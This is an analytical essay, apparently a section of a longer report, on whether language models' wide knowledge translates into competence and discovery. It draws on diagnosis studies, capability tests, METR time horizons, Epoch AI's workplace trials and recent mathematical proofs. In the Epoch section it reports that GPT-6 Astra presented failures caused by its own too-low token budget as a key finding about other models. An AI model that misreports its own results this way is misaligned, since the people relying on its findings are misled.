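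The time limit can even determine whether people or AI agents score higher. *VeriWeb* (2025), another test of web research, puts human performance at close to 100 percent, but that is true almost by definition, because people supplied the official answers in sessions of one to two hours. When other people had only 12 minutes per task, about as long as AI research agents took, they did much worse, and agents could beat them.

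Agents also lose accuracy when they work quickly. *CAP* (2026) tested agents and people on tasks that required 2 to 14 websites. People averaged 16.3 minutes per task. Two commercial agents each took less than two minutes, and they ranked at the bottom for how much of the task they completed.

### Microsoft's diagnosis study

The best evidence on professionals with reference materials comes from a study that Microsoft published in *Science* on 22 October 2026 and announced under the title *Building Medical Superintelligence*. Microsoft's system correctly diagnosed 83 percent of a set of very hard cases. Physicians got 36 percent right with textbooks and online references and 22 percent without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

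*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the test. It used 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which chooses cases for difficulty and teaching value. The physician or the AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient, such as a report that a 29-year-old woman has a sore throat, with swelling and bleeding around the tonsils. At each step, they can ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis.

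A language model with access to the full case file answers questions from the physician or the AI. It gives only the information they ask for, and it makes up a plausible result if they order a test that isn't in the file. Another language model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and scores it from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct because the diagnosis would lead to largely the same treatment as the published one.

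Microsoft's system has one language model play five doctors who discuss the case. One doctor keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, and another looks for evidence against the leading one. This arrangement explains only a small part of the result. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 model was right 78.6 percent of the time on its own and 81.9 percent as a panel of five. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, also attributes much of the improvement in the *Science* study to better underlying models.

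In the 2025 version, the AI's only options were questions, tests and a diagnosis, so it had no way to search the web. If the same was true in 2026, this is a comparison between a model working from memory and people with reference materials. The materials closed less than a quarter of the gap:

(36 − 22) ÷ (83 − 22) = 23 percent

One case suggests why references helped so little. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. A reference work can describe the effects of hand sanitizer, but a physician has to suspect it before looking it up. The panel of five asked about it early and got the diagnosis right. The same model working alone suspected an antibiotic, ordered expensive scans and got the diagnosis wrong.

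The comparison favors the AI in several ways. The physicians were generalists working alone, whereas hospitals normally pass such cases to specialists or teams. The cases come from every branch of medicine, so most fall outside any one doctor's field. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic to expect one doctor to master every branch, and ask whether AI should be compared with a hospital team instead. The physicians also worked through a text chat, so they couldn't see or examine a patient.

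The model may also have known some of the cases already. In 2025, Nori and colleagues checked for this with the 56 newest cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended, and the AI did about as well on those. But the best results in 2026 came from GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, newer models whose training text may include discussions of some of the same cases.

Microsoft also tested more typical cases from emergency departments, on which the AI scored 80 percent and physicians 47 percent. This 33-point gap is smaller than the 47-point gap on the hard cases, as we would expect if the AI's advantage came partly from knowing rare diseases. But the AI was still well ahead on the more typical cases.

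These figures don't show that patients would do better. All the patients in the journal's cases were ill, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure how often the AI would diagnose a disease in a healthy person. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a hospital in Boston.

### Chatbots and search engines in the hands of the public

A model that beats physicians in a simulation may still be no more useful to a patient than a search engine. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave about 1,300 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems. Some used a chatbot, and others used whatever they would normally use at home, often a search engine.

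Given the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition about 95 percent of the time. People who used these models named one less than 35 percent of the time, no better than people without them. Participants often left important details out of their descriptions or overlooked a correct suggestion. The models are now old, and a newer one might ask better questions. But people who don't know which symptoms matter have trouble using a chatbot, just as they have trouble using a search engine.

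A language model can save people time on simpler tasks. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023), people choosing between cars finished faster with a language model than with an ordinary search engine, and were about as accurate on routine questions. But when the model gave wrong figures, many people accepted them without checking. Search results let people compare several sources, though they still have to judge which ones to trust.

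People with search may also overestimate what they know, seemingly because they mistake access to knowledge for their own knowledge. In *Searching for Explanations* (2015), Fisher, Goddu and Keil asked some participants to look up explanations online, such as how a zipper works, and told others not to use the internet. All of them then rated how well they could explain unrelated topics without outside help. Those who had searched rated themselves higher, even in experiments where their searches had failed to find an answer.

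This matters when a person is deciding whether to look something up or ask a specialist. Someone who has just read three web pages about contracts may feel ready to write one. Reading a chatbot's fluent answer could easily have the same effect, so the finding gives no clear reason to prefer search or chatbots.

### Which advantages survive

The table below gives percentage scores from the tests that allow at least part of the comparison. Dashes mark missing scores.

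| Test | Person from memory | Person with search | Model from memory | Model with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quizbowl bonus questions, teams of up to three people | 43 | – | 59 | – |
| SimpleQA Verified | – | – | 56 | near 100 |
| GPQA, people outside their own field | – | 34 | near the maximum | – |
| Microsoft's hard diagnoses | 22 | 36 | 83 | – |
| BrowseComp | – | 29 | – | 84 |
| K-BrowseComp, 60 questions | – | 15 | – | 43 |

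No test has all four scores, and every row involves different models and people. Still, models lead in every row that has scores for both sides, including the two where only the people could search.

Search removes models' advantage in recalling isolated facts more completely than any of their other advantages. A model that knows the longitude of Lilongwe saves its user a minute of searching. Much of models' lead on AA-Omniscience probably comes from recalling such facts, since a program wrote its questions from published sources, although some of those sources may be hard to find or expensive to read.

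Models keep much more of their advantage in breadth over people with search access when a question requires knowing what to look for. The physicians could look up any disease, and the outsiders in GPQA could look up any term, but models working from memory did far better than either group. A model can use its knowledge to come up with the right idea before anyone has named it, which a search engine can't easily do for a person. These results are evidence against the view that the models have only a superhuman memory, because people with access to far more stored text than the models had still did worse.

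The people in these comparisons were generalists, outsiders or ordinary web users, so the hardest baseline for a model to beat is still a specialist searching within their own field. Specialists know the right terms, can tell a good source from a bad one, and can look up whatever they have forgotten. In many fields, I expect the specialist to beat a model that works from memory, but I'm not confident which would do better if the model could search too.

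Search does little to help a person match a language model's range of languages. Someone who knows no Finnish can look up every word of a Finnish contract and still be unable to write one. An online translator would help a lot, but modern translators are also neural networks trained on text, so the person would be relying on another machine with much the same ability.

Models are still faster than people when both can search, but by much less. Searching slows models down too, because they have to open pages, read them and try again. *VeriWeb* puts the typical time for a research agent at about 12 minutes, compared with one to two hours for the people who produced the official answers. The agent is therefore five to ten times as fast, whereas a model can write about thirty times as fast as a person speaks.

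## Whether recall brings competence

A model that diagnoses hard cases better than physicians who can consult textbooks must be applying its knowledge as well as storing it. But it can know far more in total than a physician and still do many parts of a physician's job badly. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have each distinguished having knowledge from being able to use it.

### Knowing that and knowing how

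In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that something is so from knowing how to do something. Someone who can recite a hundred maxims about chess may still play badly. More maxims won't necessarily help, because the player has to pick the right maxim for the position and apply it well. If that took a further maxim, the player would need another to apply that one, and so on. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson objected in 2001 that knowing how to do something is itself knowledge of a fact, that a certain way of doing it works. Even if they are right, someone can know everything in a chess manual and still lack the knowledge that makes a good player.

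Ryle's distinction between knowing how to do something and knowing facts about it is easy to apply to surgery, since a text model can only describe an operation. It is harder to apply when the work itself produces text, because a model that writes a sound lease has drafted a lease as well as shown that it knows what one contains.

Psychologists test crystallized intelligence with vocabulary and general knowledge questions, and fluid intelligence with puzzles such as continuing an unfamiliar pattern. Scores on the two are correlated, partly because people use fluid intelligence to acquire knowledge. But fluid scores usually start falling in early adulthood, decades before vocabulary scores do.

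In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience and prior knowledge into skill at new tasks. By this definition, a chess program that needed millions of games to become good, and can do nothing else, has great skill but little intelligence. Developers can raise a system's skill at almost any task by giving it more practice, so a high score is hard to interpret without knowing how much practice the system had.

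A sceptic who follows Ryle suspects that a model can recall legal facts but can't do legal work. One who follows Chollet can accept that the model does legal work well, and doubt only that it would cope with a case unlike those it was trained on.

### Why an exam can qualify a lawyer but not a model

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the candidates in a law exam would make competent lawyers, and that 80 percent of these pass. Only 10 percent of the others pass, because few people can memorize that much law without understanding it. The chance that someone who passes is competent is:

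(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 89 percent

Suppose that we are just as unsure about a model beforehand. But a model that would make a bad lawyer passes 75 percent of the time, because its training text included the textbooks and thousands of old exam answers. The chance that a model that passes is competent is then:

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.75) ≈ 52 percent

The exam has hardly changed our estimate, although the questions and the pass mark were the same.

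Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, give a more general version of this argument. People misunderstand a concept in only a few, predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define it wrongly and also write every haiku wrongly in the same way. A few well-chosen questions, which the paper calls a keystone, can therefore rule out every misunderstanding that people have. If f* is the correct interpretation of a concept, a keystone is a minimal set of questions S such that:

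if a person's interpretation f agrees with f* on every question in S, then f = f*

A model might misunderstand the concept in a way that no person does. It could then answer every question in S correctly and still go wrong elsewhere, so an exam that reliably tests people's understanding may not show whether a model understands the concept.

In psychology, a test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that methods developed for human test scores can mislead when researchers apply them to language models. The methods produced one dominant ability that seemed to be mostly a proxy for model size.

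In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell uses Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s, as a warning. Hans tapped out answers with its hoof, but investigators found that it usually failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, because it had been reading the questioner's posture. Asking more arithmetic questions of the same kind would not have revealed this.

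The argument also applies to failures. A silly mistake is weaker evidence of general incompetence in a model than in a person. In 2024, leading models often miscounted the r's in "strawberry", partly because they process tokens rather than letters. We would not expect a person who made that mistake to write working software, but those models could write quite a lot of it.

### Defining a concept and using it

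Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models can use the concepts they define. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2 percent of the definitions were correct. The models then had to judge whether examples fitted a concept, create examples under given constraints, and edit examples to make them fit or not fit.

Models failed 40 percent of both the creation tasks and the editing tasks for concepts they had defined correctly. They also misjudged about 27 percent of the examples. The published failure rate for judging examples is 55 percent because the researchers doubled the raw rate, so that random guessing would count as 100 percent failure.

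GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that didn't rhyme, then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that supposedly impressed Catherine the Great.

Some of this gap may exist in people too. Many students can define the sunk cost fallacy but fail to spot it, although the paper assumes that anyone who can define a concept can use it. The examples of psychological bias were Reddit posts labelled by experts, who could reasonably disagree. The failed rhyme is harder to dismiss, because a person who can explain the scheme and hear that a word doesn't fit would normally choose another word.

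All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current models. Reasoning before answering did not reliably solve the problem at the time. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, was the best of the seven at judging examples but tied for worst at editing them.

### Combining two facts

Competence involves combining facts, as when a lawyer connects a tenant's 2019 lease to a 2018 change in the law. In *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, Press and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-3 models on simpler combinations, such as finding the calling code of the country where Frida Kahlo was born. Even when the models could answer both parts separately, they got about 40 percent of the combined questions wrong. Larger models recalled more facts but failed to combine them at about the same rate.

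To give the calling code of Frida Kahlo's birthplace immediately, a model has to get from Kahlo to Mexico, and from Mexico to its calling code, in a single pass through its layers. If it writes "Mexico" first, it can start the next pass from there. Press and colleagues found that writing out the steps narrowed the gap between knowing the separate facts and combining them. In *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024), Balesni and colleagues trained models on pairs of invented facts. The models combined the facts no better than chance when they had to answer directly, but did well when they could write out the steps.

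Most current models write such steps without being told to, so this failure matters much less than it did. But in both experiments the models were asked to combine the facts, whereas the lawyer has to notice unprompted that the date of the lease matters.

### Doing the work of a research group

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the work by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of their work if an employee had submitted it.

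In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models with a token budget so low that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Astra almost certainly had the relevant facts about token budgets in its weights, but it didn't attribute the failures to its own set-up. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style and still produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer made a clean one.

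*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in a second round in November met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. The models often reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt, and preferred their own output to better work by people.

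The 17-point difference between two models with nearly equal benchmark scores supports the argument about exams more directly than the potemkin study does, but it comes from one employer and a small set of tasks. "None on any task" sounds worse than it is, because Epoch had removed a charting task after finding that Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. If testers drop each task that models master, the remaining tasks will always show models failing. Two Claude models also matched an outside contractor at analyzing a data center.

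### Tasks that take a person more than a day

The best-known evidence that models can do long pieces of work comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on tasks, most of them in software, and then gave the same tasks to models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR assumes that success falls smoothly as tasks get longer, roughly as follows:

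chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and k sets how steeply the chance of success falls as t grows. When t equals h, the chance is 50 percent. The figures reported for GPT-6, 12 hours at 50 percent success and 70 minutes at 80 percent, fit this curve with k at about 0.6. On the same curve, its horizon at 90 percent success would be about 18 minutes.

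The best models had horizons of about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimization tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

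Such results are very hard to explain by recall alone. A program that takes a skilled person three working days involves hundreds of decisions that depend on earlier ones, and the model has to find and fix its own mistakes. Some parts may resemble code in its training text, but human programmers also reuse a lot of code.

The figure of 27 hours is much less certain than the conclusion that models can do long tasks. Early in the year, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time hardly changed under different assumptions. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that applied here, the true figure could be anywhere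 from 12 to 62 hours.

The time a task takes people also isn't a consistent measure of how hard it is for models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were about equally hard for models. Above 30 minutes, longer tasks were steadily harder. The early growth in time horizons was therefore less impressive than it looks, but there is less reason to discount the growth since then.

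Models did worse in METR's tests when the work required judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Tasks that researchers hand over

OpenAI has published success rates for tasks that its researchers gave to AI agents in their daily work. As The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains, the company estimated how often agents finished without anyone stepping in:

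| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents therefore succeeded about half the time on tasks of two to four hours, far shorter than METR's 27 hours. The two figures come from different models and tasks. Success rates at least doubled in seven months, perhaps partly because researchers learned which tasks to give the agents.

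The gap widens when the work has to be reliable. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that at 80 percent success, horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. By Naam's figures, OpenAI's horizon at that rate was about 12 minutes. Some of the tasks may have been impossible, an objection Naam considers, and a human colleague might also have failed some of them or needed to ask a question. Even so, ordinary work is probably harder for models than METR's tasks, because people rarely write down everything a task requires.

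Performance also varied widely by type of work. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents passed 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks in inference (the running of trained models). In September, OpenAI had announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks of up to a few days. A system that finished only 35 percent of day-long tasks without help would need a good deal of supervision.

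### Choosing the next experiment

Poor judgment also limits how much models can contribute to research. Hong and colleagues report that in Epoch's tests, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could carry out.

OpenAI researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed in interviews, according to The Rundown AI. But they said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for pre-training GPT-6.2 Astra, and one researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

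If those accounts are right, models can do more than recite research. Recall may have helped, since a model that remembers thousands of papers can draw on them when it suggests an idea. But interviews are weaker evidence than a controlled comparison with people working alone, and the researchers still criticized the agents' research judgment. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) answers no, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

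### Separating knowledge from reasoning

Most tests mix recall and competence. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) introduced ADeLe, a method that rates how much of each ability a question demands. It has separate scales for knowledge of fields such as the natural sciences and for abilities such as logical and quantitative reasoning. A model's score on each scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds about half the time.

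The method shows that a test's name can be misleading. One set of civil service exam questions meant to measure logical reasoning also required a lot of specialized knowledge. A model could fail it for lack of facts, and its developers might wrongly conclude that it couldn't reason.

Zhou and colleagues found that a model's level on the knowledge scales depended mainly on its size, while training models to reason raised their levels on several other scales. DeepSeek's pair of models showed the same pattern. If models could only recall, they would fail questions that require reasoning however much they knew, and extra training in reasoning would not help. The models in this study are now old, but the same method could show whether today's models have improved more in knowledge or in reasoning.

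### How far "only recall" still fits

Newer models have closed some of the gaps that sceptics once pointed to. Chollet's 2019 paper came with a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few colored grids and applies it to a new one. General knowledge hardly helps. GPT-4o solved about 5 percent of them, but in December 2024 OpenAI's o3 solved 76 percent within the contest's cost limit and 88 percent with far more computing power. OpenAI had trained o3 on some of the public puzzles, so Chollet's question about practice still applies. Kearns mentions studies in which changing the names in an arithmetic problem lowered models' scores. That weakness probably matters little in models that now prove new theorems.

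Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judges that Fable 5.2 is "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and that its remaining gaps are no longer simple errors or hallucinations. Models still invent many answers to hard closed-book questions, but they invent fewer when they can search and check their work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, notes Anthropic's report that Fable 5.2 controls physical robots much better than earlier Claude models did, even on tasks it was never explicitly trained for. Physical tasks such as unscrewing a bottle cap with a robot arm are very different from reciting text.

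"Only recall" is therefore a false description of current models, which have a great deal of know-how in Ryle's sense, above all in programming and mathematics. Chollet's complaint holds up better, because software can check answers automatically in these fields, which lets developers give models enormous amounts of practice. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in these fields, but not on a fourth, which gives models only five attempts at unusual programming problems and no outside tools. However, the data for the fourth measure covered a shorter period.

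The robot results suggest that some ability carries over to less familiar work, but Epoch's office tasks and METR's test designs show that it carries over unevenly. A model's success at programming is therefore weak evidence that it would make a good lawyer, since no software can check whether a lease will protect the tenant. A law firm would learn more by giving the model some old cases and having its lawyers grade the results without knowing who wrote them.

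## Whether wide knowledge leads to discoveries

A model can learn to draft a lease from the thousands of leases in its training text, but no text contains a discovery that nobody has made yet. Discovery is therefore the hardest test of whether wide knowledge is a capability. An argument older than language models implies that they ought to do well on it. Some discoveries start with two published facts that nobody has put together, and a reader who knows both can make the connection without an experiment.

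### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, published the best-known example in *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986). People with Raynaud's disease have attacks, usually brought on by cold, in which the small arteries of the fingers narrow and the fingers turn white and numb. Medical papers had reported that many patients had unusually viscous blood, and that their platelets, the cell fragments that start clots, clumped together too easily. Other papers, mostly concerned with heart disease, had reported that fish oil made blood less viscous and platelets less likely to clump. Swanson joined the two:

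1. Fish oil reduces blood viscosity and the clumping of platelets.
2. People with Raynaud's disease tend to have viscous blood and platelets that clump.
3. So fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease.

Anyone with a good medical library could have checked the first two statements. But the two groups of papers did not cite each other, and nobody had published the third statement. Swanson called such conclusions "undiscovered public knowledge". Two years later he published another, linking magnesium to migraine.

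The third statement is only a hypothesis. Fish oil might change the blood too little to matter, or viscous blood might accompany the disease without causing the attacks. Reading led to a good hypothesis, but doctors had to test it on patients to find out how far it was true. In 1989, a small controlled trial found that fish oil delayed attacks in the cold for patients who had Raynaud's disease on its own, but not for those who had it as a result of another illness.

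### Why specialists miss such links

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones explains why researchers would leave such links undiscovered. A researcher has to learn what is already known in a field before adding to it. As knowledge accumulates, each new generation must either study longer or learn a smaller part of it. Jones found signs of both in American patent records. Inventors were getting their first patents at a later age, switching fields less often and working in larger teams.

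Specializing makes sense for each researcher, but it reduces the chance that anyone reads about both fish oil and Raynaud's disease. Teams solve only part of the problem, because someone first has to realize that a Raynaud's specialist should talk to someone who studies fish oil. *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?* (Ritter, 2026) points out that American productivity growth is lower than in the 1950s and 1960s, although research has expanded. Many economists think that accumulated knowledge has made new discoveries harder, while the White House's science office appears to blame universities and funding agencies.

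This burden mostly doesn't apply to language models, since a developer can add a field by adding its texts to the training data. If Swanson and Jones are right, a model that has learned all the medical literature should find many links that specialists have missed.

### Patel's question

For several years, models seemed to find no new connections. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* (2025) quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asking why models that had memorized nearly all of human knowledge had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Patel thought a moderately intelligent person who had memorized that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a possible cure, which is almost exactly Swanson's method. The economist Tyler Cowen, who co-writes the blog, had joked in 2023 that the models had made discoveries but nobody had asked them. By February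 2025, Cowen was less sure, and he passed on Patel's report that nobody had given a good answer to the question.

The joke contains a reasonable answer, though. Models respond to prompts, and few people would think to ask about fish oil and Raynaud's disease together unless they already suspected a link. Models can often combine two facts when a question mentions both, but Swanson had to notice the connection without such a question.

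Gwern, in *LLM Daydreaming*, takes this further. A model's weights are usually frozen after training, so it can't build on what it worked out yesterday. It also does no thinking between prompts, whereas people often have ideas about one subject while they are busy with something else or resting. Gwern proposes a loop to imitate this:

1. Software picks two items at random from a store of facts.
2. A model looks for a connection between them that isn't obvious.
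3. A second model grades the idea for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. The software adds the best ideas to the store, where later rounds can combine them with other items.

Most pairs would lead nowhere, so Gwern guesses that this could make a model up to 20 times as expensive to run, which few users would pay for.

Telling good ideas from bad ones may be a bigger obstacle than the cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the store covers 20,000 topics, and that one pair in 100,000 has a valuable link that nobody has noticed:

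20,000 × 19,999 ÷ 2 ≈ 200 million pairs, of which 2,000 have a valuable link

Suppose also that the second model recognizes all 2,000 but wrongly accepts 1 percent of the other pairs. It would then approve about 2 million worthless ideas, and only one approved idea in a thousand would be good. Nobody could run 2 million clinical trials to find the good ones. In mathematics, by contrast, software can quickly check complete proofs and reject the invalid ones. We would therefore expect models to make discoveries in mathematics well before they make them in medicine.

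Discussing Patel's question, the blogger Sean Goedecke noted that models might need to do physical experiments to make discoveries, but that this could not explain why they had made no progress in mathematics. He also suggested that models might need software to help them have ideas, like the software that already helped them write programs.

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, saw a more fundamental limitation. According to a March 2025 report on Slashdot, he argued that models only fill in the blanks between existing facts, and that real breakthroughs require a system to question its own training data. But Swanson also filled in a blank between existing facts, so Wolf's argument doesn't explain why models had failed to make discoveries like his.

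Patel may also have expected too much of people, because knowing the relevant facts is often not enough for them either. Farmers bred animals selectively for thousands of years before Darwin and Wallace proposed natural selection, and most educated people of Darwin and Wallace's time knew about breeding.

### A year of mathematical discoveries

Models have made many discoveries. According to *The Mathocalypse*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), OpenAI released 372 mathematical results on 6 October 2026. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers.

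Some of these results also went against expert opinion, which weakens Wolf's objection. The time a computer needs to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers grows roughly as n to some power, and many experts were extremely confident that the lowest possible power was 2. OpenAI proved that it is 9/4. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had not expected anyone to prove soon that it was above 2.

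So Patel's premise is out of date, but it is still unclear whether breadth leads to discoveries. A model could prove a theorem by reasoning well about one field, or by making far more attempts than a person would, without using its knowledge of any other field. To tell whether breadth helped, we need to know what the models contributed and where their ideas came from.

The clearest statement of a model's contribution concerns minimum spanning trees. Given a network with m possible links, each with a numerical weight, the problem is to find the set of links that connects every point with the lowest total weight. An ideal method would take time proportional to m. A method from 1995 achieved this on average by making random choices. Bernard Chazelle published the best method without randomness in 2000. It took time proportional to m × α, where α grows so slowly that it stays below 5 for any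 network that could exist. An online list of open problems still included *Minimum Spanning Tree* in August 2026.

Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song removed the factor α in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) quotes them as saying that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically GPT-6.2 Astra on its Ultra and Max effort settings. The three then checked, simplified and clarified the argument. Aaronson's wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had earlier spent about two years on the problem.

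This is strong evidence that a model can have original ideas, but weaker evidence that the ideas came from its breadth of knowledge. Specialists had known the earlier work on spanning trees for decades, so the model needed more than knowledge of that work. It may have borrowed a technique from another field, but the statement credits the model with the ideas and does not trace where they came from. The model ran at high effort settings, which suggests that long reasoning mattered a good deal.

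In other papers from the same month, people and models shared the work more evenly. *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026) is about choosing a spanning tree that can carry all of a network's traffic without overloading any one link. Claude Opus 5.5 found the first version of the method and a proof that the problem is hard to solve even approximately. The human researchers simplified both. They also connected the hardness result to an earlier paper, although we might have expected a model with such wide knowledge to make that kind of connection.

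*A Low-Diameter Nash-Williams--Tutte Theorem* (2026) proves a result that GPT-6 Astra suggested. The researchers had already shown how to find nearly k spanning trees with certain properties in a network, and they asked the model whether this could be improved. After "extensive exploration", the model suggested that all k trees were possible and proposed an approach. The researchers then developed a proof with a substantially different structure. The model's most valuable contribution may have been suggesting that the stronger statement was true, since people rarely spend months trying to prove something they think is false.

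### Did distant fields help?

The proofs about permanents and determinants are a better test, because people had already sought such proofs using a distant field. The determinant and the permanent are both numbers calculated from a square table of numbers, and their formulas differ only in some plus and minus signs. Computers can calculate determinants quickly. In the 1970s, Leslie Valiant conjectured that no comparably short calculation exists for permanents. Ketan Mulmuley later started a research program to tackle a version of this problem using algebraic geometry and representation theory, two branches of pure mathematics far from most computer science.

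Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of Valiant's conjecture on 23 November 2026. Aaronson reports that neither used Mulmuley's program. On a first look, both proofs seemed to compress the calculation in a highly nontrivial way and then finish with diagonalization, which constructs something that differs from every item on a list. Aaronson calls this "the oldest trick in the book". The models found a more direct route than the human researchers, who had looked to distant fields.

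OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture seems to depend on a new idea rather than a borrowed one. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, it is very hard to compute approximate answers even slightly better than those existing methods give. Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, read the paper the night it was released. She told Aaronson that it introduces a completely new code, built by a strange recursive construction, instead of using the codes specialists had expected. She also found many of its citations irrelevant and confusing. A model that has read widely can cite many papers whether or not they contributed to its proof.

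These are early impressions from two experts, and few people had understood any of OpenAI's October proofs when Moshkovitz wrote. A model may also use a technique from another field without naming it. On present evidence, though, reasoning and search effort explain the mathematical discoveries better than links between distant fields do. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof of the hypothesis came with 17.4 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. A person writing one line a minute for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need 145 years to write that code.

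Breadth within mathematics probably did help, since a model that knows every standard technique can try all of them. A fairer test of Swanson's idea would use a model trained only on text from before 1986. If it proposed fish oil when asked to suggest treatments for Raynaud's disease, it would have made the connection itself. Asking a current model would show very little, because its training text almost certainly includes Swanson's paper or discussions of it.

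People still contribute a lot to many of these discoveries. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) concludes that human researchers set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. By their own account, Khanna, Putterman and Song contributed little to the main ideas, but they chose to work on spanning trees. People were also already close to some of the answers. In September, OpenAI announced that an internal model had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. Guillen's *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* (2026) reports that a day earlier, Tristan Buckmaster had announced a similar result, found with Alpöge, for the related Euler equations.

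### From mathematics to the laboratory

In *A golden age of science is coming*, the economist Noah Smith (2026) expects the other sciences to speed up too, partly because Jones's burden of knowledge limits models less than people. People need decades to reach the edge of a field, while a model can take in the whole literature very quickly and switch to a new subject more easily. Smith adds that a model can show human scientists where the edge is, so they don't have to find it themselves.

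Mathematics already provides some evidence for that last claim. VentureBeat mentions a 16-year-old who solved combinatorial conjectures with an AI system she ran from her laptop. She can't have had the years of training that Jones describes. Smith's examples from outside mathematics are less convincing. They include drug research with Anthropic's models, but most of that research has not yet reached human patients, and Smith describes the examples so far as minor and preliminary.

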